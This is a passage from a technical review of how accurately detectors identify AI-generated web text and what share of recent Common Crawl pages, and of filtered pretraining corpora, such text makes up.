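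A curator could treat a page as AI-generated only if both detectors flag it, which would greatly reduce false positives but miss more AI-generated text. The detectors' errors on human text are almost independent. Of 1.77 million old pages in English or partly in English, both flagged 5,278 (0.3%), close to the 5,422 expected by chance.

### AI-generated text that the detectors miss

On RAID, the two detectors had nearly the same sensitivity, 0.727 for Binoculars and 0.720 for Open Pangram, so each missed more than a quarter of the AI-generated texts. Much of RAID comes from 2023 models, so these figures may not hold for text from current models.

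The similarity disappears when people and models write together. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the co-written texts mentioned earlier, which come from AITDNA, while Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents even when a model had written more than three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flags too many documents if the goal is to count only pages that are mostly AI-generated, since it flagged at least a quarter of those in which a model had written less than a quarter of the words.

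Requiring Binoculars and Open Pangram to agree would work especially poorly on co-written text. Judging by the counts from Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram also flagged every co-written text that Binoculars caught. A curator who required agreement would therefore catch only 34% of co-written texts, the same as with Binoculars alone.

Binoculars and Open Pangram both miss much more machine text outside English. On machine text in eight other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, German and Russian, Binoculars had a sensitivity of 0.151 and Open Pangram 0.363. Pangram 4 reached 0.708 on the same texts, so the texts contain detectable signs of machine authorship that the other two miss. Visokay and colleagues did not run Binoculars on non-English web pages because they judged the results would not justify the computation required.

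Benchmarks can also overstate a detector's accuracy when they include texts from a collection it was trained on. Open Pangram scored almost perfectly on test texts from the EditLens collection, which it was trained on. When Visokay and colleagues left those texts out, the detector's average sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text fell from 0.899 to 0.725. A survey that used the higher figure to correct its results would underestimate the share of AI-generated pages by roughly a fifth.

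### Human passages inside machine text

Binoculars performs poorly on co-written text because its score is built from averages, so a few very surprising human words can outweigh many predictable machine ones.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, tested this under controlled conditions. They gave three language models the openings of encyclopedia passages, news articles and stories, and had the models continue each for about 220 tokens. They then replaced part of each continuation with human writing. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate.

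Binoculars detected 92.0% of the unmixed continuations, but only 58.8% when human passages replaced 20% of the text at random places and 65.3% when they replaced the last 20%. Some of the other detectors missed almost all of the mixed texts. The detection rate of one that uses only the average rank of each word among the model's predictions fell from 70.7% to 0.1% under random replacement.

To fix this, they cap the surprise of each token before averaging, which they call clipping. In the kettle example, a cap of 1.0 would reduce the surprise of "cola" from 2.30 to 1.0 and the score from 1.13 to 0.69. Binoculars would then flag the sentence, which would be a false positive if a person wrote all of it rather than inserting one word into machine text. The threshold therefore has to be reset after clipping. With a new threshold, clipping raised the detection rate for 20% random replacement from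 58.8% to 85.7%, and the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

The benefit was much smaller on the altered texts in RAID, where clipping added less than one percentage point for Binoculars. Those texts contain changes such as paraphrases and different spellings, and few include whole passages written by a person. Clipping might help with web pages where an employee added a few paragraphs to a chatbot's draft, but Li, Chakraborty and Tewari did not test it on web pages.

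They also prove that no detector can work beyond a certain amount of mixing. In their mathematical model, if the language model never gives a word more than R times the probability that the most similar human writer would, then replacing a fraction 1 − 1/R of the words can make its text indistinguishable from that writer's. With R = 1.25, replacing 20% would be enough. The proof assumes that someone chooses the replacements in the most deceptive way, which ordinary editors have no reason to do. Still, it implies that heavily edited text will become harder to detect as models write more like people.

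### Why Binoculars may be nearly uninformative on web pages

The Youden index summarises both kinds of error in one number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, so J is also the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags human-written and AI-generated pages equally often, and so can't distinguish them. Combining the sensitivity of Binoculars on RAID (0.727) with its false-positive rate on old web pages (0.030) gives a J of about 0.70.

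Visokay and colleagues arrived at a very different figure with a statistical model that uses both the benchmarks and the web pages to estimate the detectors' errors and the share of AI-generated pages together. For Binoculars, the index averaged 0.01 across different kinds of English page, ranging from −0.06 to 0.04. For Open Pangram, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

The estimate is low because the two detectors seldom agree on recent pages. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. The benchmark counts imply corresponding figures of about 80% on RAID and 36% on the co-written texts. In the statistical model, the low overlap on web pages is consistent with the benchmarks only if Binoculars misses most AI-generated web pages. The model estimates Binoculars' sensitivity on web pages at 4.6%, compared with 34% to 73% on the benchmarks.

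That figure describes how the detector would have performed before 2022, when there was almost no AI-generated text to detect. The model allows sensitivity to change once after that, and it estimates a large increase for Binoculars, which on the model's scale corresponds to a sensitivity of very roughly 18% on later pages. If the false-positive rate stayed near 3%, the index would be about 0.15, which is poor but better than chance.

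The result also depends on the model's design. When Visokay and colleagues held the detectors' performance constant over time, the index for Binoculars rose to between 0.10 and 0.14, but that version fitted the data much worse. When they required the index to be positive, the estimated early sensitivity rose only to 7.6%, and the fit was again worse.

Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the recent pages, so the model estimates the sensitivity of Binoculars largely from its disagreement with Open Pangram. If Open Pangram wrongly flags many more recent pages than the model assumes, the estimate for Binoculars would be too low. Such errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

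The cause of the gap is uncertain. Mixed authorship probably explains part of it, but Binoculars' results matched Open Pangram's far more often on the co-written benchmark than on the web. Product lists, customer reviews and leftover menu text on the same page may raise the score, much as human passages did in the mixing experiment. A direct test would need a large sample of recent web pages whose authors had disclosed how they used AI. Without such a test, a low flag rate from Binoculars is weak evidence that a collection of web pages contains little AI-generated text.

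## How large the share is in web crawls

Because detectors make errors, the share of pages they flag differs from the true share of AI-generated pages. Researchers who know a detector's approximate sensitivity and false-positive rate can correct for this. Most surveys of the web report uncorrected figures, which are harder to compare.

### Correcting a flag rate

The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let p be the true share of AI-generated pages, Se the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The flagged pages consist of AI-generated pages that the detector caught and human-written pages that it flagged by mistake:

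flag rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × f

Subtracting f from both sides leaves flag rate − f = p × (Se − f). Dividing by Se − f gives the correction:

p = (flag rate − f) / (Se − f)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% flags 200 of 1,000 pages. The estimated share of AI-generated pages is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or 23%. As a check, 230 AI-generated pages would produce about 165 correct flags, and the other 770 would produce about 35 false ones.

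The estimated share depends heavily on the error rates. If the sensitivity were really 90%, the same 200 flags would imply a share of 18%. If it were 72% but the false-positive rate were only 1%, they would imply 27%.

The correction divides by Se − f, the Youden index, so it becomes unreliable when a detector barely separates the two kinds of page. For example, Visokay and colleagues estimated an early sensitivity of 4.6% for Binoculars on web pages. With that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 3%, a flag rate of 5% would imply that an impossible 125% of the pages are AI-generated. With the later sensitivity of about 18%, the same flag rate would imply 13%.

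### All English pages: the Pew survey

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots dated between January 2021 and July 2026. They used Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (fully human-written) to 1 (fully AI-generated) and counted the pages that scored 0.2 or more. In July 2026, 10% of pages reached that threshold. This figure is not corrected for detector errors. About 1% of pages in the crawls from before ChatGPT also reached the threshold, and nearly all of those must be false positives.

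They chose 0.2 because it brought the results close to those of Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector that they ran on 62,370 of the pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of those pages, whereas two detectors that each flagged a random 5% would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. But the totals from the two detectors were reasonably close, which matters more for a survey than agreement on individual pages.

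In samples from 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 9% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The flag rate on .com sites rose by 1.7 percentage points between early 2024 and early 2025, and by 3.9 points over the following year.

Some of the evidence comes from counting punctuation and words rather than from a detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023, and Oxford commas were 63% more frequent. Both are more common in chatbot prose than in most human writing. Words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", also more than doubled in frequency as a group, but almost all of that rise had happened by the first half of 2024, possibly because newer models overuse different words.

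The July 2026 figure rises from 10% to 35% if we count only dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. That 35% is an average over nearly four years, including the early months when few people used chatbots. If use has grown since then, the share among the newest pages is higher.

### New pages and new articles

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured AI text in new web pages using the Internet Archive, which records when it first saved each web address. For each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 newly saved addresses and retrieved the earliest copy of each. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and ran only that paragraph through the commercial detector Pangram v3. The detector classified about 35% of the pages from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted,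 up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

The sample included at most one page from each host, such as a company's website, so a dog-walking service with five pages counts as much as a newspaper with a million. This probably raises the estimate if small sites use AI more, but a content farm with 20,000 AI-generated articles counts only once, so the net effect is unknown. Testing one long paragraph per page also leaves out pages made up of short product descriptions or lists.

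Dolezal and colleagues also measured the similarity between the pages' embeddings, on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.070 for two AI-generated or AI-assisted pages and 0.053 for two human-written ones. The pages made with AI were therefore more alike, but on average two of them still had little in common.

The highest figures come from Graphite, a marketing agency that studied only articles. Its *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, from October 2025, reports that AI-generated articles first outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024. The analysis used only one detector, Surfer, which flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. Graphite's page lists a sample of 43,000 URLs, but Axios' news report on the study, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, lists 65,000.

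Graphite replaced that study in May 2026 with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The new sample contains 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, classified each article as primarily AI-generated or primarily human-written, and Graphite averaged the three results. The AI-generated share was 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025. It then levelled off, at 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

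Correcting this figure for the detectors' measured errors barely changes it, to 49.6%. On average, the detectors flagged 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 1.1% of test articles that recent models had written. But the models wrote those test articles from start to finish, with no human editing. If the detectors catch only 80% of the AI-generated articles that people publish, the corrected share is about 62%.

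The sample is also narrow. It includes only articles with a publication date, at least 100 words of text, and a label in the page's code that identifies them as articles to search engines. Sites that compete for search traffic have the most reason to add such labels, and may also have the most reason to publish cheap AI-generated articles. The estimate that half of new articles are AI-generated is therefore weak evidence about shop pages, forums or local council pages.

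### Sites that are mostly AI-generated

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) counted websites whose informational prose is mostly AI-generated, with little human input. Evaluating whole sites reduces the problem of unreliable detectors, because mistakes on single pages tend to cancel out across many pages of a site.

For each site, the researchers selected 15 English pages that were long enough, passed a quality filter designed for training data, and did not mostly repeat other pages on the site. They scored each page with Binoculars, an AI-text detector, and a simple classifier used the spread of the 15 scores to label the site. In tests on sites of known origin, the method wrongly labelled 0.12% of human-written sites as AI-dominated and missed about 2% of AI-dominated ones.

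They then applied it to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2020 and July 2026, and classified 7.3% as AI-dominated. The share was much higher among newer sites. It rose from 2.0% of sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the second half of 2022 to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026.

That drop probably reflects an ageing detector. In September 2026, He and Govindan built 67 test sites with the latest version of a commercial AI website builder, and their method recognised none of them. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, whose prose scores close to human writing on Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. This weakness may also help explain why Binoculars flagged so few of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged in the survey by Visokay and colleagues.

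Pangram's commercial detector is more accurate than Binoculars. In a small test, it correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of them from the new AI-built sites. But classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

Websites that predate ChatGPT also contribute AI-generated text, so a site's age doesn't guarantee that people wrote its pages. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14.0% had later pages that scored clearly more like machine text than their earlier ones. When He and Govindan shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change.

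Converting a count of sites into a count of pages requires knowing how large the sites are. One group of 18 AI-dominated sites, linked to a single advertising account, contained more than 290,000 posts.

### A corrected estimate for the whole crawl

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who covered all languages and corrected for detector errors. They sampled 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains across 71 Common Crawl snapshots, from January 2019 to August 2026. A domain here means a registered name, such as wikimedia.org, and all its pages.

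They wanted to compare well-connected sites with obscure ones, but a random sample would contain few pages from well-connected sites. They therefore ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank, which scores a domain by the links to it and gives more weight to links from high-scoring domains, and divided the ranking into six tiers. The top tier holds only about 900 domains, including Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers together hold 99% of all domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

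From each crawl they took every domain in the top tier and a random selection from the other five tiers, aiming for 20,000 domains. They then drew random pages from each domain, which yielded about 72,000 pages per crawl. The sample overrepresents central pages by design, so they reweighted the results. They sorted pages into cells by language, length, tier and domain ending, estimated the AI-generated share in each cell, and weighted each cell by its number of pages in the whole crawl.

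The statistical model that produced the low sensitivity for Binoculars also estimates the shares. It is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows those ranges to fit the data. Its core is an extension of the Rogan–Gladen equation to two detectors. If θ is the share of AI-generated pages in a cell, the probability that detectors A and B both flag a page is:

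P(both flag) = θ × Se(A) × Se(B) + (1 − θ) × f(A) × f(B)

Similar equations cover pages that only one detector flags and pages that neither flags. The shares and error rates must reproduce how often each pattern occurs. For pages without English, the model has only Open Pangram's results, and the equation reduces to the ordinary Rogan–Gladen one.

The model estimates false-positive rates mainly from the 30 crawls before 2022, which serve as a control, with a separate rate for each kind of page. Its sensitivity estimates start from benchmarks of known AI-generated text. Every error rate can shift once after 2021, in case newer pages or newer language models affect the detectors differently. The model fits the share in each cell as a smooth curve over time, adjusted for the page's language, length, tier and domain ending.

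The model's estimate of the share of pages with AI-generated text in August 2026 is 23.6%. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true share is between 22.9% and 24.4% (the 95% credible interval).

| Pages in August 2026 | Fraction of eligible pages | Share with AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible pages | 100% | 23.6% |
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% |
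| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| Most central domains | 2.7% | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | about 40% | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 53.8% | 30.2% |
| 150–299 words | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Under 150 words | 21.2% | 15.2% |

The overall figure is the weighted average of the language groups. The remaining 1.7% of pages have no recorded language and an estimated share of 27.8%, so the sum is 0.359 × 32.8 + 0.250 × 20.2 + 0.373 × 17.0 + 0.017 × 27.8 = 23.6.

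Commercial sites again had the highest share, at 29.5% of .com pages, compared with 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The differences between languages and between tiers hardly changed when Visokay and colleagues adjusted the groups to have the same mix of other characteristics. So obscure sites do not have more AI-generated text merely because more of them are in English or end in .com.

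The two least central tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021, only slightly more than their share of pages.

The difference by page length may matter most for training data. Longer pages have a higher estimated AI-generated share and supply more tokens, so the AI-generated share of all tokens could be higher than 24%. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the model's assumption that the detectors are equally sensitive to long and short texts. If they miss more AI-generated text on short pages, the true difference is smaller.

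Growth has also accelerated. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. On English-only pages, the rates were 6.7 and 10.8 points.

### How firm the 24% is

The estimate covers only crawlable pages with at least 500 characters of main text. It excludes most social media, and short posts and reviews with their own pages. It is least certain for pages without English. Visokay and colleagues measured Open Pangram's sensitivity on non-English text in only some of the relevant languages, using the output of models from about 2023. Reasonable changes to the estimation model produced non-English estimates from 13.3% to 18.4%.

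The estimated overall level depends on an assumption about false positives. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2024, either AI-generated text has become more common or the detector now wrongly flags more human text. Nobody has labelled a large sample of recent pages, so we can't tell which from the data alone. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant.

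Under that assumption, the estimate for August 2026 varied only between 22.3% and 24.2% across the 15 versions of the model that allow one shift in the error rates and let the AI-generated share change over time. With no shift, the estimate was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse.

In a small pilot, however, when the false-positive rate could drift gradually after 2021, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift the model allowed. This model fitted the pilot data about as well as the one with a single shift. Visokay and colleagues rejected it because it treated the late rise in flags as false positives, which made AI-generated text appear to decline. Such a decline is hard to believe, but false positives may still have risen somewhat. The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% does not account for that possibility, so it is too narrow.

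The interval is probably also too narrow because the model treats pages from one domain as unrelated, apart from characteristics such as language and tier, even though an owner who uses a chatbot for one page is likely to use it for others. The model also assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent, but they tend to miss the same AI-generated texts. Visokay and colleagues expect this to make their estimate too low.

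### Comparing the surveys

| Survey | What it covers | Date | Detector | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |
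| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per host | Mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, primarily AI-generated | Early 2026 | Average of three | 50% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites, mostly AI-generated | Early 2025 | Binoculars | At least 25% |

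Much of the spread comes from the age and type of the pages. Surveys of new material found shares of 25% to 50%, and surveys that include old pages found 10% to 33%. Among the surveys of new material, the share is highest for articles, which chatbots produce easily, and lowest for whole sites, because one chatbot-written page among many human ones isn't enough for a site to count as AI-generated. The two 35% figures match partly by coincidence, since one is an average over nearly four years of publishing and the other describes mid-2025.

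The surveys are less independent than the number of research teams suggests, because four of the five rely at least partly on detectors from Pangram Labs. A weakness common to those detectors would affect most of the table. The company gave free access to Dolezal and colleagues and to Visokay and colleagues, who both say that it had no influence on their research. The best evidence against a large common error is that Graphite's other two detectors, which come from different companies, showed a similar trend.

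Graphite reports that growth in the AI-generated share has stopped, while Visokay and colleagues report that it has accelerated. These findings appear to conflict. A constant share among new pages makes the share among all pages rise as new pages replace old ones, but that rise should slow down. Suppose a fifth of a crawl's pages are new each year, and half of those are AI-generated. The share among all pages would then gain 9 points in a year if it started at 5%, but only about 5 points if it started at 24%.

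The acceleration therefore needs another cause. The AI-generated share of articles may have levelled off while shops, plumbers and clinics were still adopting chatbots to write their own pages, which the article survey leaves out. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI, as the sites that switched to AI suggest. A gradual rise in Open Pangram's false positives would produce the same pattern, and could also explain the faster growth in the Pew survey, which used the same detector.

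### Why two surveys of English pages give 10% and 33%

The widest gap in the table that page age and type do not explain is between the two estimates for English pages of any age. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Their latest crawls are only a month apart, and the share is currently growing by about one percentage point a month.

Weighting is unlikely to explain the gap. Bestvater and colleagues drew a simple random sample, in which each page had the same chance of selection. Visokay and colleagues oversampled central sites and then corrected for it, so both methods should describe the same mix of pages. The gap also appears within each type of site. The corrected estimate is about three times the Pew figure for both .com pages (29.5% versus about 9%) and .org pages (14.6% versus 4.6%), although the corrected figures include other languages.

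Correcting for detector errors barely changes the English figure. The parameters that Visokay and colleagues report imply a sensitivity of about 93% for Open Pangram on recent English pages, well above the 72% it achieved on the RAID benchmark. With that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, the detector would flag about 33% of pages if the true share were 32.8%.

The raw flag rates already differ, and correcting the Pew figure for detector errors does not close the gap either. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag rate of 10% becomes 9.8% if the detector's sensitivity is 93%, and 12.7% if it is 72%.

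The minimum page length accounts for a large part of the difference. Visokay and colleagues set a minimum of 500 characters, which only about 58% of all page captures meet, whereas the Pew methodology mentions no minimum. If the same fraction of English pages meets the minimum, and Open Pangram flags none of the shorter ones, a flag rate of 33% among eligible pages becomes 19% among all English pages.

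Visokay and colleagues make a similar comparison. They write that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction, but they don't show how they derived this range. Pew's 10% lies below the range, although they write that the range "brackets" it.

The definition of an English page may matter too. The 32.8% applies to pages where Common Crawl detected only English. If the Pew sample also includes pages with a second language, the comparable corrected share is 27.6%, or about 16% after the adjustment for length. But then it would be unclear why Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of all old pages in the Pew survey. In the survey by Visokay and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 28.5% of the old pages in English and another language.

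That leaves one estimate of 16% to 19% and another of 10%. The two remaining differences are the score threshold and the text that the detector received. Bestvater and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2. Visokay and colleagues chose the score at which Open Pangram flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but they do not state its value. If that score is well below 0.2, they would count many lightly edited pages that the Pew survey leaves out.

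Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page, while Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's plain-text version, which also contains menus and footers. An AI-generated article with these around it might score below 0.2, but nobody has tested this on the same pages.

The results for old pages point towards a lower threshold or cleaner text as the cause. In the survey by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, or about 2.6% after the same adjustment for length. The Pew figure was about 1%. The survey's set-up therefore flags roughly twice the share of pages that the Pew set-up does, both on recent pages and on old ones that contain almost no AI-generated text. A difference in sampling would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

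Which figure is more accurate depends on what the additional flagged pages contain. If most of them are human drafts that a chatbot polished, the surveys differ mainly in how much AI editing makes a page count as AI-generated. If menu text keeps the detector from recognizing AI-generated text, 10% is too low. If Open Pangram mislabels recent human writing as AI-generated more often than it did old pages, 33% is too high.

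The ages of the pages are also a reason to suspect that the two English figures are inconsistent. If 35% of new pages contain AI-generated text, an all-pages share of 32.8% would require 94% of pages (0.328 / 0.35) to date from after ChatGPT's release, which seems too many. If half of new pages contain it, 66% would be enough. So if the 32.8% figure is right, either more than 35% of new pages contain AI-generated text, or owners have used AI to rewrite many older pages.

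Researchers could test this directly with fairly little work by running both the main text and the whole-page text of a few thousand recent English pages through a stronger detector. Bestvater and colleagues ran Pangram 3.3 on the whole-page text and got totals close to their own. Visokay and colleagues ran the newer Pangram 4 only on web pages from before 2022, so their results cannot show how many flags on recent pages are correct.

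### The forecast of 90% by 2026

News reports often compare such results with an older prediction. According to Axios, Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

The original claim is more cautious and covers more than text. Europol's *Facing Reality*, a report on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio), cites unnamed experts who estimated that "as much as" 90% of online content "may" be synthetic by 2026. Europol does not present this upper estimate as its own research. eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology* dates the report to 28 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release.

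The report defines synthetic media as media that AI has generated or manipulated, and gives gaming as one of its main uses, so a survey of web text can't test a claim about all such media. But as a prediction about text, 90% was far too high. New English articles had the highest share in these surveys, at about 50% in early 2026.

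## How much AI-generated text remains after filtering

Most crawled pages are never used to train a model, so the share of AI-generated text may differ greatly between a crawl and a training corpus. *GEM* reports that likely AI-generated text makes up less than 0.5% of its filtered corpus, compared with the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the August 2026 crawl. Filters may have removed nearly all of the AI-generated text, but the gap could also come from the age of the crawls or from the detector.

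The *GEM* team started from raw Common Crawl data and followed the cleaning steps of RefinedWeb, an English web corpus released in 2023. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) lists those steps as extracting the main text, identifying the language, applying rules against malformed and repetitive pages, and deleting exact and near-duplicates. None of these steps checks who wrote a page. The *GEM* team then screened the cleaned text with Binoculars. The appendix that reports the 0.5% figure does not give the crawl dates, the score threshold, the number of documents screened or any correction for the detector's errors.

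### What a figure below 0.5% can mean

In the survey by Visokay and colleagues, Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% of English pages from before 2022. At that setting, it would flag pages in a corpus with no AI-generated text at about six times the rate *GEM* reports. A study by He and Govindan found a higher rate near the detector's default threshold, where it flagged 5.4% of 7,998 pages saved before ChatGPT's release. Those pages came from sites that later switched to AI-generated text and may not be typical.

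Filtering can reduce false positives by removing short pages and leftover menus. As He and Govindan added page filters, the proportion of human-written sites that their method mislabelled fell from 1.7% to 0.12%. Cleaner text may therefore explain part of the low *GEM* figure. A stricter threshold is also a likely explanation, but it would make the detector miss more AI-generated text. On the RAID benchmark, tightening Binoculars' threshold to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the proportion of AI-generated texts it misses from 20% to 27%.

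Suppose *GEM* used a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, as Hans and colleagues did in their main tests, and flagged exactly 0.5% of documents. The corrected share of AI-generated documents would be (0.5% − 0.01%) / (sensitivity − 0.01%).

| Assumed sensitivity | Where the value comes from | Implied share of AI-generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 72.7% | Binoculars on RAID | 0.7% |
| 34.1% | Binoculars on co-written texts | 1.4% |
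| 10% | A guess for a strict threshold on web pages | 4.9% |

These are illustrations, not estimates. Visokay and colleagues measured the first two sensitivities at a looser threshold, so the sensitivities at 0.01% would be lower and the implied shares higher. But if the false-positive rate on the filtered text were 0.5%, the same flags would be consistent with no AI-generated text at all.

Text from the newest models would make the figure even less informative. In 2025, He and Govindan tested an AI website builder whose typical page had a Binoculars score of 0.86, low enough to be flagged at the default threshold of 0.901. After the company updated the builder in September 2026, the typical score was 0.97, close to the human average. A stricter threshold would be lower, so it would catch even fewer of these pages.

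The precision of the estimate also depends on how many documents were screened. If the team had flagged 3 documents out of 1,000, the flag rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%. With a million documents, this sampling error would be negligible.

### Old crawls contain little to remove

A corpus from before ChatGPT contains almost no AI-generated text, however it was filtered. *GEM* doesn't say when its data was collected. The only hint is a citation of the 2020 paper that introduced C4, a corpus built from a single 2019 crawl. The citation may be only a general reference to Common Crawl, but if the data does come from that period, almost all text flagged as AI-generated would be false positives.

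A corpus that includes recent crawls can still contain little AI-generated text if most of its pages come from older crawls. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that about 2% of eligible pages contained AI-generated text in February 2023, 11% in January 2025 and 24% in August 2026. If a corpus draws equally on 100 crawls, and AI-generated text makes up 5% of the 8 latest crawls and none of the others, the overall share is 0.4% even before filtering.

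The deduplication method affects how much text from old crawls stays in the dataset. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls in FineWeb, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models, so they chose that method. As a result, an unchanged page can appear in FineWeb once for every crawl that captured it.

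Deduplicating each crawl separately, rather than across crawls, can greatly lower the AI-generated share. For example, if one human-written page appears unchanged in 50 crawls and one AI-generated page appears unchanged in 5, deduplicating each crawl separately leaves 55 documents, of which 5 (9%) are AI-generated. Deduplicating across crawls leaves one copy of each page, so half of the documents are AI-generated. The AI-generated share of a filtered corpus is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the crawl dates and the deduplication method.

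### What rules and deduplication remove

Blocklists and repetition rules work well against crude machine text. Some website owners set traps that feed AI crawlers endless linked pages of nonsense, in which each word is chosen only because it tends to follow the one before it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran archived trap pages through a reproduction of FineWeb's filters, which kept only 3.0% of them. The paper also identified one such page in the released FineWeb corpus, where the language filter had scored the nonsense as English with a confidence of 0.985.

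This result supports *GEM*'s claim that filters remove most synthetic spam, but it provides little evidence about chatbot prose, which lacks the defects that the rules detect. Penedo and colleagues, for example, remove a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these rules removed about 22% of tokens in their test, but they would not remove a chatbot's guide to descaling a kettle written in full paragraphs.

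Address blocklists have a similar limitation. *Olmo 3* removed roughly 1% of its pool by deleting pages with banned words in their addresses. An AI-generated recipe site has an ordinary address, so this step would leave it in.

Minimum-length rules may raise the AI-generated share. He and Govindan required at least 200 tokens of text, which removed about two-thirds of the English pages in their recent sample. Visokay and colleagues estimate a higher AI-generated share on long pages than on short ones, so removing short pages is unlikely to lower the share.

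Deduplication catches AI-generated text only when the wording repeats. A common method, MinHash, compares the five-word sequences in two documents. Let s be the number of sequences the documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. Penedo and colleagues compute 112 short numerical fingerprints for each document, arrange them in 14 groups of 8, and treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any group match. The probability of a match is:

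P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Overlap in five-word sequences (s) | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.96% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 0.1% |

MinHash deduplication would remove most copies of a chatbot article that a site publishes under 50 town names. But two separately generated articles about kettles may make the same points in the same order and share few exact five-word sequences, so MinHash would keep both. Embedding-based deduplication could catch some of these pairs, but it would also delete some human-written articles on the same subject.

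### Filters that may favour AI-generated text

Some older pipelines keep only predictable text. CC-100, a multilingual corpus, retains pages that have low perplexity under a simple word-sequence model trained on Wikipedia. Chatbot prose also tends to have low perplexity, which is why Binoculars can detect it. A filter like CC-100's can therefore keep a page for the same reason a detector flags it. This effect may be weak, because a word-sequence model measures predictability differently from a modern language model.

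Quality classifiers matter more today because they discard so much. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifiers behind two leading corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, remove about 90% of the data. Both classifiers remain in use. In October 2026, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* extended them to other languages and tested the results on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

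The DCLM classifier was trained with Reddit posts and instruction data as good examples and ordinary web text as bad examples. Language models generated the instruction data, as *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) also notes. If the web text came from DCLM's own pool of crawls, which ends before 2023, it contained almost no chatbot prose. Words that chatbots overuse would then have been far more common in the good examples, and the classifier could have learned to treat them as signs of quality.

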